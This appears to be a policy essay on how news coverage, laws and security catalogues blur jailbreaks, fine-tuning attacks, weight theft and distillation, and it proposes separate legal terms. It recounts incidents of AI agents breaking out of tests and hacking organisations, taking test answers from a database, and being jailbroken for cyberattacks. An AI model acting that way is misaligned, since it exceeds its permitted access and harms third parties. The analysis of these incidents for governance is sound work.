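In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had jailbroken Claude and used it in a hacking campaign. Fox Business headlined its report *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. "Weaponize" could mean a jailbreak, a fine-tuning attack or the use of a stolen copy. The hackers were using Claude on Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic could ban their accounts, which would not have stopped them from using a stolen copy. "Autonomous" could also mislead, since people had chosen the targets.

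The news aggregator Particle News gives a clearer summary of a case in which a hacker used Claude to steal about 150 gigabytes of Mexican government data. The summary uses "steal" to refer to the government's files and specifies that the hacker got past Claude's safeguards with a jailbreak. It also reports that Anthropic banned the accounts involved and that researchers found at least 20 vulnerabilities that the hacker had exploited. These details show that Anthropic and the Mexican agencies each had something to fix.

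IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* says that Amazon researchers "coaxed" a model into explaining restricted cyberattack methods, which is a good plain word for what a jailbreak does. Their findings led to a US government order against Anthropic. Anthropic's account sounds less serious. It says the researchers' technique got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Neither account suggests that anyone had taken the model.

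### Distillation as theft

WIRX's report on Huizenga's bill has "theft of AI technology" in its headline, so a reader could reasonably conclude that American companies need better server security. But account checks and traffic monitoring would do more against distillation.

eSecurity Planet instead used "distillation attacks" in the headline of its report on the September advisory. That term is less familiar, but it doesn't suggest that anyone broke in.

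### Models that left their tests

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it didn't know which model was responsible, "whether a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one". Four days later, *Hugging Face Confirms Data Breach Caused by Autonomous AI Agent* (Alger, 2026) still attributed the breach to an unidentified AI.

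On 21 July, OpenAI announced that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, were responsible, which was neither of the possibilities Hugging Face had suggested. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left its classifiers off to measure the most they could do on a hacking test. Nobody had jailbroken them. The models found a previously unknown flaw in third-party software inside the test environment, reached the internet and took test answers from Hugging Face's database.

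Based on its two guesses, Hugging Face had already complained that the attacker was bound by no usage policy, while hosted models' safeguards blocked its own investigators when they tried to analyse the attack. They used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. The complaint about the investigators is still fair, and OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders fuller access. But stronger defences against jailbreaks wouldn't have stopped this attack, because OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards.

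O'Brien's headline for the Associated Press described the models as "going rogue", and Reuters wrote of a "rogue agent that escaped". This is partly fair, since nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face. But "rogue" describes only what the models did, and Dubach's blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recommends keeping that separate from what the surrounding system permitted.

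Weaknesses in the surrounding system had helped make the attack possible. OpenAI's later technical report describes how agents had compromised the same third-party software earlier in July, through a different flaw, and caused an outage. It also concludes that the guardrails OpenAI uses in its products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. A reader who blamed only the model would miss the repairs needed elsewhere. OpenAI had to improve its containment and monitoring, the software's maker had to fix the flaw, and Hugging Face had to close two holes in how it processed datasets.

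Axios handled the story well. Its report covers the escape and the flaw that made it possible, and mentions that OpenAI had intentionally reduced the safeguards.

Anthropic then checked its own tests and disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Fortune, 2026) and *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies* (Zimmermann, 2026) both described an escape. But the models didn't have to defeat any barrier to get online. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's summary, a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that ran the environment, knew about it. The models' instructions described the environment as simulated and without internet access.

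"Hacked" accurately describes what Claude did to the three organisations, two of which hadn't noticed, according to PBS. "Broke out" is misleading because it makes the incident look like evidence that Claude can defeat a working barrier, when the more urgent task was to check that the barrier existed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also used "hacks", but reported Anthropic's explanation that they happened because of a third-party company.

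Semafor made the distinction in one sentence, writing that OpenAI's models had exploited vulnerabilities to escape, whereas a misunderstanding had in effect left Claude's cage open. It also warned that bad actors can easily remove the safeguards from open-weight models. They can do this by fine-tuning the model or editing its weights directly, and a reader can tell from the warning that stronger test environments wouldn't prevent it.

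Semafor reported that OpenAI's agents broke into "at least five companies". That count probably combines two things OpenAI described: a compromise of Hugging Face's platform, and the use of publicly exposed credentials to enter one account on each of four other services. Entering a customer's account is an intrusion, but it doesn't mean the service's own security failed. Reuters was more precise when it reported that the agent had compromised "a customer at" Modal Labs, a second technology company.

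Authorised tests can cause similar confusion. In June, Senator Mark Warner said the head of the National Security Agency had told him that Mythos had penetrated nearly every classified system on which the agency tested it. IBTimes UK ran the headline *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. The Associated Press reported a more limited claim from an unnamed US official, that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities within hours but could not necessarily exploit them in that time. Either way, Anthropic was working with US intelligence agencies, and such tests are meant to find weaknesses before an enemy does.

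### The twelve reports

In the table, "little" means that the wording is unlikely to mislead a reader about who was at fault or what could be fixed.

| Report | Wording | What happened | What a reader could get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yildirim | "Hacked Anthropic" | Researchers entered business systems but did not reach the weights | From the headline alone, that Claude was compromised |
| Abdullahi | "Breached Anthropic's Business Systems" | The same intrusion | Little |
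| Greig | "Stole data, billing info" | Intruders at Fireworks AI also reached incomplete weights | From the headline alone, that no model was at risk |
| Tom's Hardware | Unauthorised "access" | Outsiders used Mythos without permission | Little |
| Fox Business | "Weaponize" | Hackers jailbroke Claude on Anthropic's servers | That they had their own copy, so Anthropic couldn't cut them off |
| WIRX | "Theft" | Foreign laboratories trained models on American models' answers | That securing the weights would stop them |
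| eSecurity Planet, on the advisory | "Distillation attacks" | The same practice | Little |
| Axios | "Escaped their sandbox" | OpenAI's models left a test with reduced safeguards and entered Hugging Face's systems | Little |
| Fortune | "Broke out of its cage" | Claude attacked real organisations from test machines left online by mistake | That Claude had defeated a working barrier |
| Semafor | Cage "left open"; guardrails "removed" | The same Claude incidents; separately, people can strip safeguards from open-weight models | Little about Claude, but "five companies" may overstate what OpenAI's models did |
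| Associated Press | "Identified vulnerabilities" | Mythos found flaws during an authorised test | Little |
| IBTimes UK | "Cracked" | Apparently the same testing, as a senator described it | That a hostile intruder had got into classified systems |

Many of the misleading words are in headlines, which have little room for detail and which reporters often don't write. But the better headlines add only a word or two, such as "business systems" or "distillation".

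### How Time summarised the incident laws

The Hugging Face attack also led reporters to ask whether OpenAI had been obliged to tell anyone. Booth's Time article *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) describes California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act together. It says companies must disclose a critical safety incident only when it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

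This summary applies one condition to every kind of incident and omits the separate one for stolen weights. Under California's law and New York's amended one, a developer must report a theft of weights once it results in a single death or bodily injury, and can wait until then however dangerous the model is. Booth's readers would wrongly expect a developer to report a theft as soon as it put more than 50 people at risk, and would wrongly think one injury from a stolen copy was too minor to report.

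"Companies must report stolen weights only after someone is hurt" would have been short enough for a news article.

Booth's conclusion that the law didn't compel OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack is more convincing. No injuries were reported, so probably only California's clause on deceptive models could have applied, and New York's amended law wasn't yet in force. "Disclose" is also imprecise, because the required reports go to officials in confidence, and OpenAI could report an incident like this one without the public hearing of it.

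Booth quotes a post in which Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the version the legislature first passed would have required disclosure. Bores blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change. He is probably right about the first version, which covered a model acting without a user's request if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI called the attack "unprecedented", so it would have had trouble arguing that the attack showed no such risk.

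Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank, told Booth that the laws set the reporting threshold so high that companies will report "only the most grievous incidents". The criticism is fair for the rule on catastrophes, but not for the rule on stolen weights.

Booth also writes that no laws govern the security of internal deployments, meaning models that a company uses only in-house. That claim is too broad, because SB 53's clause on securing unreleased weights covers an internal prototype. But OpenAI could have met that clause and still tested its models in an environment they could leave.

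## Why the texts merge the routes

Some legislators and drafters of codes blurred the routes too, even though they had much more room for detail than headline writers do. There are several plausible explanations, and some can be checked against the notes that some drafters left on why they chose their wording.

### Three faults

A text can merge routes by using one term for several of them. In the AI Act's Recital 115, "circumvention of safety measures" covers both jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. A text can also name one route and omit another. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe how they secure their weights, but mentions neither jailbreaks nor fine-tuning by customers. Or a text can suggest the wrong remedy for a route it names, as Recital 115 also does, since most of its suggested measures do nothing against a jailbreak.

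The faults suggest different causes. A drafter who merges routes may not know that they differ, or may think the difference doesn't matter. Leaving a route out may be deliberate. A wrong remedy suggests that the drafter considered the route but treated it as a different kind of problem.

| Explanation | What would show it | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Drafters define harm by its outcome | A statement that the route doesn't matter | Statements in favour of outcomes, but about which defences to use |
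| Drafters avoid terms that will date | A term that they left out for this reason | Documented for lists of defences, not for names of attacks |
| Bargaining cuts categories | A category that disappears after objections | Documented for reporting duties in California |
| Drafters leave detail to codes and standards | An explicit referral to another text | Well documented in the EU |
| Safety and security belong to different professions | Negotiating papers that show who proposed the wording | The division is documented; its effect on laws is inference |
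| Researchers use "jailbreak" for fine-tuning | A drafter who relied on such a definition | Loose definitions exist; their influence is inference |
| Companies gain from words such as "theft" | A company's request for the word | The motive is plausible; its influence is inference |

### What changed between the drafts of the EU Code

The EU Code has the fullest drafting record. Independent experts wrote it in four versions, the first published on 14 November 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). The second and third versions include notes on what the drafters changed.

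| Version | Jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks | Weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | The measure on safeguards names neither | A separate part of the same measure covers "possession" of unreleased weights |
| Second draft | The new safety commitment names neither | A new security commitment sets RAND's SL3 as the benchmark |
| Third draft, March 2025 | The safety commitment still names neither | Developers may choose how to reach at least SL3 |
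| Final version, July 2025 | Measure 5.1 names both as examples | The commitment covers unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft, without a RAND level |

The drafters distinguished misuse from theft from the start. The first draft covered both in one measure, but that measure had separate parts for the risks of using a model and the risks of possessing its weights. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) turned these parts into two commitments.

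Jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks took longer to appear. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the safety commitment mentions fine-tuning only as a way to train refusals. But the drafters evidently knew that the two attacks differ, since their list of ways people might lose control of a model separates "intentional modifications" from "attempts to bypass safeguards".

The phrase "fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking" appeared only in the final EU Code, which has no notes on changes to its commitments. The drafters introduced the pair with "e.g.", so they probably meant it as two familiar examples of attacks on a safeguard, but that is a guess.

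Some of the wording on theft became less precise after the third draft. That draft defined unreleased weights as those not made available for download "by the Signatory", and the security duty lasted until the developer deleted the weights or decided to release them. Dropping both phrases from the final version created the loophole for thieves who post a model online. California's legislators used "unreleased" later that year without defining it. The third draft's definition would have settled whether the word covers models sold through an API.

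The drafters may just have wanted a shorter text. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote in their opening statement to the third draft that they had concentrated on streamlining and simplifying the text (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025).

### Outcomes, dating and detail left to others

In the second draft, the drafters wrote that an "outcome-based approach is likely most effective" for safety. In the third, they applied the same idea to security after complaints that the earlier requirements were too prescriptive. In both cases they meant that a developer could choose its own defences as long as these reduced the risk enough or stopped the relevant attackers, not that it could ignore how an attack works. The third draft required developers to write scenarios that traced the "pathways to harm", including negligent, reckless and deliberate misuse.

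The outcome explanation fits SB 53 better. The law requires developers to describe how they mitigate "catastrophic risks", which it defines largely by deaths and damage. But this explanation is an inference from the wording, and it doesn't explain why the law specifically mentions the security of weights.

The fear that a text will become outdated is better documented. The second draft warned that a fixed set of safeguards "may be outdated (or worse, actively counterproductive)" in future. Oliver and colleagues made "future-proof" wording one of their principles, and suggested referring to sources that others keep up to date, such as incident databases and technical standards.

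However, the drafters did use some technical terms. In the second draft they required at least 256-bit encryption for stored weights, but only encouraged developers to consider a list of safety measures. They explained that few safety solutions were known to work. The level of detail therefore depended on how settled the defences were. This explains why Measure 5.1 gives no figure for robustness, but hardly explains a merged term. "Jailbreak" and "fine-tuning" are no more likely to become outdated than "confidential computing", which the drafters kept.

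The best-documented explanation is that drafters expected others to supply the detail. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the AI Act as a product-safety law that relies heavily on harmonised standards, which are operational rules that European standards bodies write. The third draft of the Code describes it as a possible bridge until such a standard exists.

When a law leaves detail to later texts, those texts can correct its faults or create new ones. The EU Code corrected much of Recital 115's confusion by putting jailbreaks and theft under different commitments. But its drafters left the responsibilities of downstream modifiers to separate guidance. The European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* promised that this guidance would explain how far the rules apply to people "modifying or fine-tuning" a model. The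 guidance set the threshold at one-third of the original model's training compute, and almost everyone who removes a model's refusals will use less than that.

### What bargaining changed

Companies had many chances to influence the EU Code. Oliver and colleagues count 427 submissions to the initial consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, from industry, academia and civil society. The chairs also held workshops for providers.

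According to the notes to the third draft, the drafters dropped a requirement for companies to assess whether they had followed their own frameworks, because many participants, especially providers, had complained about paperwork. To give developers more flexibility, the drafters also stopped requiring them to collect information through licences, which weakened one way for developers to find out what people do with a downloaded model.

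The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in the drafting, complained that the third draft had moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". This supports the view that the drafters had weakened some duties, but the complaint was about transparency rather than attacks. The drafters added jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks to the text after these complaints, but the bargaining explanation predicts the opposite.

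There is better evidence that bargaining caused omissions in the United States. Legislative staff attributed SB 53's narrower reporting triggers to concerns from the bill's opponents, and New York then copied those triggers. This explains why developers needn't report a theft that has injured nobody. It doesn't explain the merged wording, and New York's amendments removed some of that wording from the security clause.

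### Safety and security as separate professions

Safety specialists usually try to stop a system from harming its surroundings, while security specialists try to protect the system from attackers. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows that this division is much older than AI. Governments negotiated separate treaties on nuclear safety and nuclear security, for example. In AI, a safety programme at the US National Science Foundation excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, while the defence research agency DARPA funded such work separately.

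Qi and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how the division between safety and security could lead to an omission. Academics might ask for "AI safety" rules and mean them to include security, but officials who are used to separating the two might write rules about safety alone.

The division between safety and security could also explain why Recital 115 suggests the wrong remedies. By the convention Rescorla describes, misbehaviour is a safety problem when nobody intended it and a security problem when someone supplied malicious input. A jailbreak is therefore a security problem, though the EU Code's drafters put it under safety. Recital 115 treats it as a cybersecurity problem and suggests the remedies a cybersecurity specialist would know best. This seems the most likely explanation for the mistake, but only the negotiating papers could confirm it.

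Neither profession's definition fits all three routes. Weight theft is clearly a security problem, but someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model on their own computer isn't attacking anybody's system. Jailbreaks are also hard to classify, because rewording a refused request isn't enough to show malice. Rescorla points out that chatbots sometimes refuse innocent requests, which gives honest users a reason to try again, and that some users don't know which limits the designers meant to impose.

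Qi and colleagues want risk management to cover both objectives explicitly, because an attack on a system is often the first step towards harm outside it. They apply this to a dispute about whether jailbreaks matter. Critics had argued that the bomb-making advice from jailbroken models was too naive to be dangerous. A security specialist could reply that the safeguard is a critical part of the system, so breaking it is a failure even if the advice is poor. Studying such failures early also helps developers prepare for more capable models.

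That is a good reason to test safeguards before a model becomes dangerous, but a weaker basis for a legal duty, since a developer would have to treat every harmless jailbreak as a breach. There is also a case for judging safety and security separately. Qi and colleagues point out that a safeguard that fails against attackers may still prevent accidental harm, and a single verdict on whether it "works" would hide this.

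### How researchers use the words

Some researchers define "jailbreak" so loosely that a legislator could easily take it to include fine-tuning. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) first defines jailbreaking as crafting prompts. It later allows for "prompt engineering or other techniques" and describes an attacker as "manipulating model parameters", often through a prompt. The phrase "manipulating model parameters" fits fine-tuning much better than prompting.

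Other researchers group the attacks without confusing them. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classifies attacks by whether they start from data or a model, and which of the two they affect. Jailbreaks, harmful fine-tuning and poisoning (planting bad examples in the training data) are in the same class because all three use data to make a model misbehave. Copying a model through queries is in another class, and a break-in that copies the weights has no obvious place in the scheme.

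This grouping is useful for studying attacks, but a regulator who adopted it would lose the distinction between attacks that change the weights and attacks that don't. Still, Wang and Luan name each attack separately and list earlier surveys devoted to jailbreaks and to harmful fine-tuning, so drafters who consulted this literature could have found separate terms. Loose definitions may have encouraged some drafters to merge the routes, but the notes on the EU Code's safety commitments don't cite any such definitions.

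### Who gains from "theft"

Describing distillation as theft can benefit a developer because it makes a commercial dispute sound like a property crime. That may help the developer get sanctions against a competitor when closing accounts hasn't worked. But having this motive doesn't show that companies chose the word.

The sponsors of H.R. 8283 and the BLADE Act justify merging the routes by saying that copying a model's abilities does much the same damage as stealing it. Companies don't always call this copying theft. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, forbids "model distillation". Researchers used language similar to the bills' three years earlier. Wang and Luan list a 2023 survey of "model extraction (stealing)". Legislators could have borrowed the idea from researchers, from companies or from each other.

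### The case for broad wording

Drafters may also merge routes for good reasons. Attackers can combine them, for example by fine-tuning a stolen model. Wang and Luan note that attackers can also use a copied model to design inputs that mislead a model, and argue that treating each attack as independent is inadequate. If each route had its own rule, a developer that had seen only a harmful answer wouldn't know which rule applied until it finished investigating.

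The route also makes no difference to the victims. When attackers shut down a hospital's network, the patients are in the same danger whether the attackers jailbroke a model or stole its weights. A law that protected patients from only one of these routes would be hard to defend. Rescorla argues that safeguards can't stop sophisticated users, who can turn to open models, so policy has to focus on the effects of misuse. Better hospital security, for instance, would help whichever route the attackers took.

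Narrow terms also leave gaps. A rule about fine-tuning might not cover people who remove refusals by editing the weights directly. A rule about jailbreaks, fine-tuning attacks and weight theft would not have covered the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test.

Developers may also prepare only for what a rule mentions. The EU Code's drafters proposed in the second draft that larger companies spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety work, but removed the figure because companies could game it. The third draft also made clear that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks even if the Code has no specific measure for them.

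These are strong arguments for a broad duty to prevent harm, but not for giving every route the same remedy. A duty can be broad and still name the routes. In Measure 5.1, the term "adversarial pressure" can cover new attacks, while the examples name two familiar ones for developers. Even the argument that attackers combine routes depends on telling them apart, since one attack can interfere with another. Wang and Luan cite research in which planting a hidden weakness in a model made the model harder to copy through queries.

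## What separate terms would change

Drafters could take separate terms from the catalogues of AI attacks that security organisations already publish. These catalogues differ, though, on what counts as a jailbreak and on whether copying a model's answers belongs in the same category as copying its weights.

### How existing vocabularies sort the attacks

NIST, the US standards agency, separates jailbreaks from fine-tuning attacks most clearly. Its report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack that uses prompts to get round restrictions on a model's outputs. It uses "fine-tuning circumvention" for fine-tuning that removes refusals or other safeguards inside the model. Both enable misuse, but a jailbreak needs only "query access", the ability to send the model requests, while fine-tuning circumvention needs "model control", the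 ability to change its weights. Model control covers both a paid tuning service and a downloaded copy. A law that borrowed the term would still have to distinguish the two, because the developer can watch and stop only what happens on the tuning service.

NIST's taxonomy classifies copying a model through queries as a privacy attack called "model extraction", which aims to learn about the model's architecture and weights. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that queries can't recover an exact copy but can be enough to build a different model that performs about as well. This resembles distillation, though a distiller usually wants the model's abilities and doesn't care about its original weights. The taxonomy has no entry for an ordinary break-in because it covers only attacks that exploit the way models learn from data.

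MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), an American non-profit's catalogue of attackers' techniques, defines jailbreaks much more broadly, to include modifying a model's weights or safety mechanisms as well as prompting it. By that definition, someone who fine-tunes the refusals out of a stolen copy has jailbroken it. Fine-tuning also appears under "Poison AI Model", so the same act has two possible labels. MITRE is more precise about copying. It separates taking files by conventional hacking from training a copy on a model's answers, and lists both as ways to commit "AI Intellectual Property Theft".

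OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, ranks ten such risks for applications that use language models. Neither jailbreaks nor theft appears in the headings. A jailbreak fits best under prompt injection, and OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* (2025) covers manipulated fine-tuning data. That entry fits an outsider who tampers with a company's training better than a customer who deliberately removes the refusals from his own version of the model. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* (2025) groups copying a model through its outputs with attacks that run up a company's computing bill. This grouping is reasonable for people who build applications, since limits on heavy use help against both, but it would be an odd way to organise a law.

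| Vocabulary | Prompt jailbreak | Fine-tuning attack | Weight theft by break-in | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | "Jailbreak" | "Fine-tuning circumvention" | No entry | Close to "model extraction" |
| MITRE | "LLM Jailbreak" | "LLM Jailbreak" or "Poison AI Model" | "Exfiltration via Cyber Means" | "Extract AI Model" |
| OWASP | Best fit is "Prompt Injection" | Best fit is "Data and Model Poisoning" | No heading | "Unbounded Consumption" |
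| Gomes | No row | "Safety guardrail removal via fine-tuning" | No row | "Model extraction / distillation" |

NIST and MITRE define "jailbreak" differently, which could change what a law requires. If a law required developers to make their models resist jailbreaks, an open-weight developer would have to prepare for clever prompts under NIST's definition. Under MITRE's, it would also have to prepare for users who fine-tune their own copies, which is much harder. If the law didn't define the word, a court would have to choose between the two definitions.

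### Matching threats to layers of governance

Gomes asks who or what could reduce each threat. His table covers five threats from open-weight models and four layers of governance. Two of the threats, covert large-scale deployment and evasion of sanctions, have little to do with safeguards. The other three are below.

| Layer | Removing safeguards by fine-tuning | Extraction or distillation | Large-scale misuse |
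|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips that log training runs; limits on computing by unverified programs | Hardware that shields the weights | Limits on computing by unverified programs |
| Software | Safety tests before release and after changes | Watermarks and model fingerprints | Output filters and restrictions on use |
| Institutions | Required adversarial testing; norms for releasing models | Registries of where models came from; licensing | International standards; incident reporting |
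| Liability | Product liability for companies that deploy modified models | Liability for infringing intellectual property | Criminal and civil liability for foreseeable harm |

The table is useful because it assigns only part of the work to the developer, and because it shows how a merged category leads to the wrong remedy. Hardware that shields the weights can stop an intruder from reading them, but someone distilling the model needs only its ordinary answers. Limits on computing power would do little against fine-tuning, because removing safeguards takes so little of it.

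### A robustness duty for each kind of release

Measure 5.1 of the EU Code names fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks together and asks signatories to consider their release strategy. A clause could instead spell out which tests go with which kind of release. This wording is only an illustration:

> 1. If people can prompt the model through a service, the provider shall have independent testers attack it with all safeguards running, and shall report how long the testers took to obtain harmful help.
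> 2. If customers can fine-tune the model through a service, the provider shall repeat that test on versions the testers have fine-tuned, including with disguised training files.
> 3. If people can download the weights, the provider shall assume that users will remove all refusals and filters, and shall test what skilled attackers could then do with the model.
> 4. The provider shall offer each kind of access only after completing the corresponding test, and only if the remaining risk is acceptable.

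If this clause had applied to Moonshot, the company would have had to complete the first test before it began serving Kimi K3 on 16 July and the third before it published the weights on 27 July. A good result on the first could not have replaced the third. For open-weight models, the clause adopts the strict reading of Measure 5.1, under which weak safeguards aren't acceptable just because nobody has strong ones. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss comes close to what the third paragraph requires, so the test is feasible, at least for a large company.

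Smaller developers would find it harder to pay for skilled attackers. Some might stop publishing weights, and the public would lose useful models that posed little danger. A legislator could limit these effects by applying the clause only to models with systemic risk, as the EU Code does. A legislator more worried about theft could require the third test for hosted models too, because thieves can also remove refusals and filters.

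The clause still sets no pass mark, but officials would at least see how long each provider's safeguards lasted. They would have to read the figures carefully, since a company could get a flattering result by hiring weak testers or giving them too little time. Vassilev and colleagues also warn that tests can miss weaknesses that attackers with more time, resources or luck would find, and that results go out of date as new attacks appear. Repeating the first two tests after launch would help, because the developer can still change a hosted model. If the model is downloadable, the developer could only use a later test to warn people about the copies already in circulation.

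### A trigger for stolen weights

California requires developers to report stolen weights only after someone dies or is hurt, and New York will do the same from 2027. A separate trigger could remove that condition for theft without touching the rest of the law. For illustration:

With a separate term for theft of model weights, a law could require a developer to report within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that a person or AI system has, without permission, copied all or part of a covered model's unpublished weights, or gained access that would have allowed copying. This duty would apply whether or not anyone had come to harm. The report would have to state whether the developer believes that copying took place, and why. A company that holds weights for a developer would have to tell the developer within 24 hours of having such grounds. Weights would count as unpublished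 unless the developer had chosen to offer them for public download.

The third paragraph addresses the EU Code's broad use of "exfiltration", which covers both looking at weights and copying them. The fourth would have applied to Fireworks AI in October if any of the incomplete weights belonged to a covered model. The last clarifies that a model sold only through an API still counts as unpublished, and that the duty continues even if thieves post the weights online.

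The table below adds this trigger to the state laws' existing clauses and applies it to the six events from the earlier comparison.

| Event | Does the new trigger apply? | Change in California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak yields weapons help, but nobody comes to harm | No, because the user never reached the weights | None |
| A customer removes safeguards through a tuning service, and the developer catches him | No, because the weights stayed on the developer's servers and out of his reach | None |
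| Someone copies the weights, with no known misuse | Yes, in 72 hours | The theft becomes reportable |
| A stranger fine-tunes an open-weight model, and the result causes an injury | No, because the developer published the weights | None |
| A competitor sends a hosted model millions of queries to train its own | No, unless the queries revealed some of the weights | Usually none |
| A jailbreak contributes to a chemical attack that kills three people | No, because nobody copied or reached the weights | None |

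Only the result for theft clearly changes, but that is where an early report is most useful. In the earlier example of a theft discovered on 3 March, the developer would have to report the theft by 6 March, whereas California's current law gives it until 25 June. In the EU, where theft must already be reported within five days, the trigger would shorten the deadline by two days and end the argument over whether a theft that has had no consequences yet is a "serious incident".

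Better terms can't settle the five other results, which depend on policy choices. Legislators could require reports of harmless jailbreaks, but they would have to decide that the warnings were worth the extra paperwork. California's law may not cover the three deaths because its casualty threshold is high, and the natural fix is to lower it for every route. The EU Code already requires a report of any death in which a model was involved, whatever the route. A special rule for deaths after a jailbreak would be worse, since families and officials would care just as much about deaths after a fine-tuning attack.

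### Separate bans on copying weights and copying outputs

H.R. 8283, the leading bill in Congress on "model theft", penalises distillation but probably misses an intruder who copies the weights without querying the model. Two rules would avoid that. As an illustration:

> No one may knowingly copy all or part of a model's unpublished weights, by any method, without the owner's permission, or knowingly use or pass on such a copy. No one may use false identities or stolen accounts to collect a model's outputs on a large scale for training another model. Neither rule applies to good-faith research into safety or security.

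The intruder breaks the first rule, and a laboratory with thousands of fake accounts breaks the second. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot breaks neither, nor does a laboratory that openly buys access and trains on the answers. The owner would have to rely on its contract with that laboratory, much as Maldonado recommends for H.R. 8283. Legislators who found that too lenient could widen the second rule to cover large campaigns that violate the owner's terms, without changing the first.

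Separate rules would also allow separate remedies. A court could order a thief to destroy the stolen weights and any copies. An order to destroy a distilled model would be harder to justify, because that model may contain a lot of its developer's own work and data from other sources. Only stolen weights literally give the copier unlimited use of the original model without paying its owner, although MITRE's catalogue says the same of distillation.

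The boundary between the two rules isn't always clear. Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment in which Carlini and colleagues used only queries to work out one layer of a commercial language model, apart from some mathematical ambiguity. Other researchers have recovered simple models from their hardware's electromagnetic signals. In both cases, researchers obtained weights without opening a file. The words "by any method" put both under the first rule, which depends on what the copier obtains. That wording also makes the research exemption more important, because without it the first rule would ban experiments that help developers find such leaks.

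### What the extra terms would cost

Some attacks would fit two categories. NIST's taxonomy describes attackers who tamper with training data so that a particular word later works as a universal jailbreak. The tampering changes the weights, but the person who exploits it only has to type the word. The taxonomy also notes that prompts attackers develop on an open-weight model sometimes work on a hosted one, so the hosted model's developer may never see the jailbreak being developed. Overlap is easy to handle in a reporting rule, because a company can give more than one label, but harder in a criminal law, where prosecutors might charge the same conduct twice.

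Other attacks would fit no category. On 31 July 2026, MITRE added a technique in which attackers alter the instructions packaged with a model file. The altered file can change how the model behaves for everyone who runs it, even though the weights are unchanged and no user has typed anything unusual. A law limited to prompts, fine-tuning and stolen weights would not cover this technique. Every list therefore needs an entry for other methods, or a broad duty that covers what the list omits.

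Legislators could avoid frequent amendments by referring to an outside catalogue, but publishers revise catalogues for reasons unrelated to the law. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, OWASP dropped "model theft" as a category in its 2025 edition, so a law that relied on that heading would have lost its reference even though the danger remained. A law could cite a dated version, as OWASP's 2026 edition does when it maps its risks to nine other frameworks, but someone would then have to keep the date current. MITRE added entries to its catalogue in March, April, June and July of 2026.

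Companies might also choose the label that carries the lighter duty. Suppose an intruder uses an employee's stolen password to run an internal model for a week. If theft is reportable and misuse isn't, the company has a reason to call the event account misuse and avoid looking closely at whether the intruder could have copied the weights. The illustrative trigger makes this harder because it covers any access that would have allowed copying. Legislators could also require a company that can't tell what happened to use the label with the stricter duty. A dishonest company might still escape notice, but it would take a bigger risk than if it could choose between two plausible labels.

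The number of extra reports depends mainly on which routes get their own reporting trigger. A trigger for completed thefts would add few reports, while one for every successful jailbreak could overwhelm an agency. Extending the theft trigger to cover mere access to the weights would add more, especially when one break-in at a host exposes many customers' weights, but the number would probably still be manageable.

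### A cheaper option: naming the route in the report

Legislators could leave the duties broad and require companies to state the route whenever they report an incident. The form might offer these choices:

- prompts to an unaltered model
- fine-tuning through a service
- changes to a downloaded or stolen copy
- access to the weights, with or without copying
- collection of outputs to train another model
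- an AI system acting without a user's request
- another method, with a description
- not yet known

A company would tick every choice that applied and correct its answer as it learned more. If someone removed a stolen model's refusals and then used it to hurt a person, the report would show both the theft and the later change, and officials could ask about each. Existing codes wouldn't work as well, because MITRE's code for a jailbreak also covers altered weights, and NIST's index has only one numbered entry for misuse of generative AI, prompt injection.

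Some evidence suggests that incident records often lack this kind of detail. For its 2026 list, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents involving language models from public vulnerability databases. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that 6,639 contained enough information to classify, which leaves 1,075, or about 14%, that did not. OWASP was sorting incidents into its own ten risks rather than by attack route, so the share that omitted the route might be higher or lower. A required field for the route would reduce such gaps and add a few minutes to each report.

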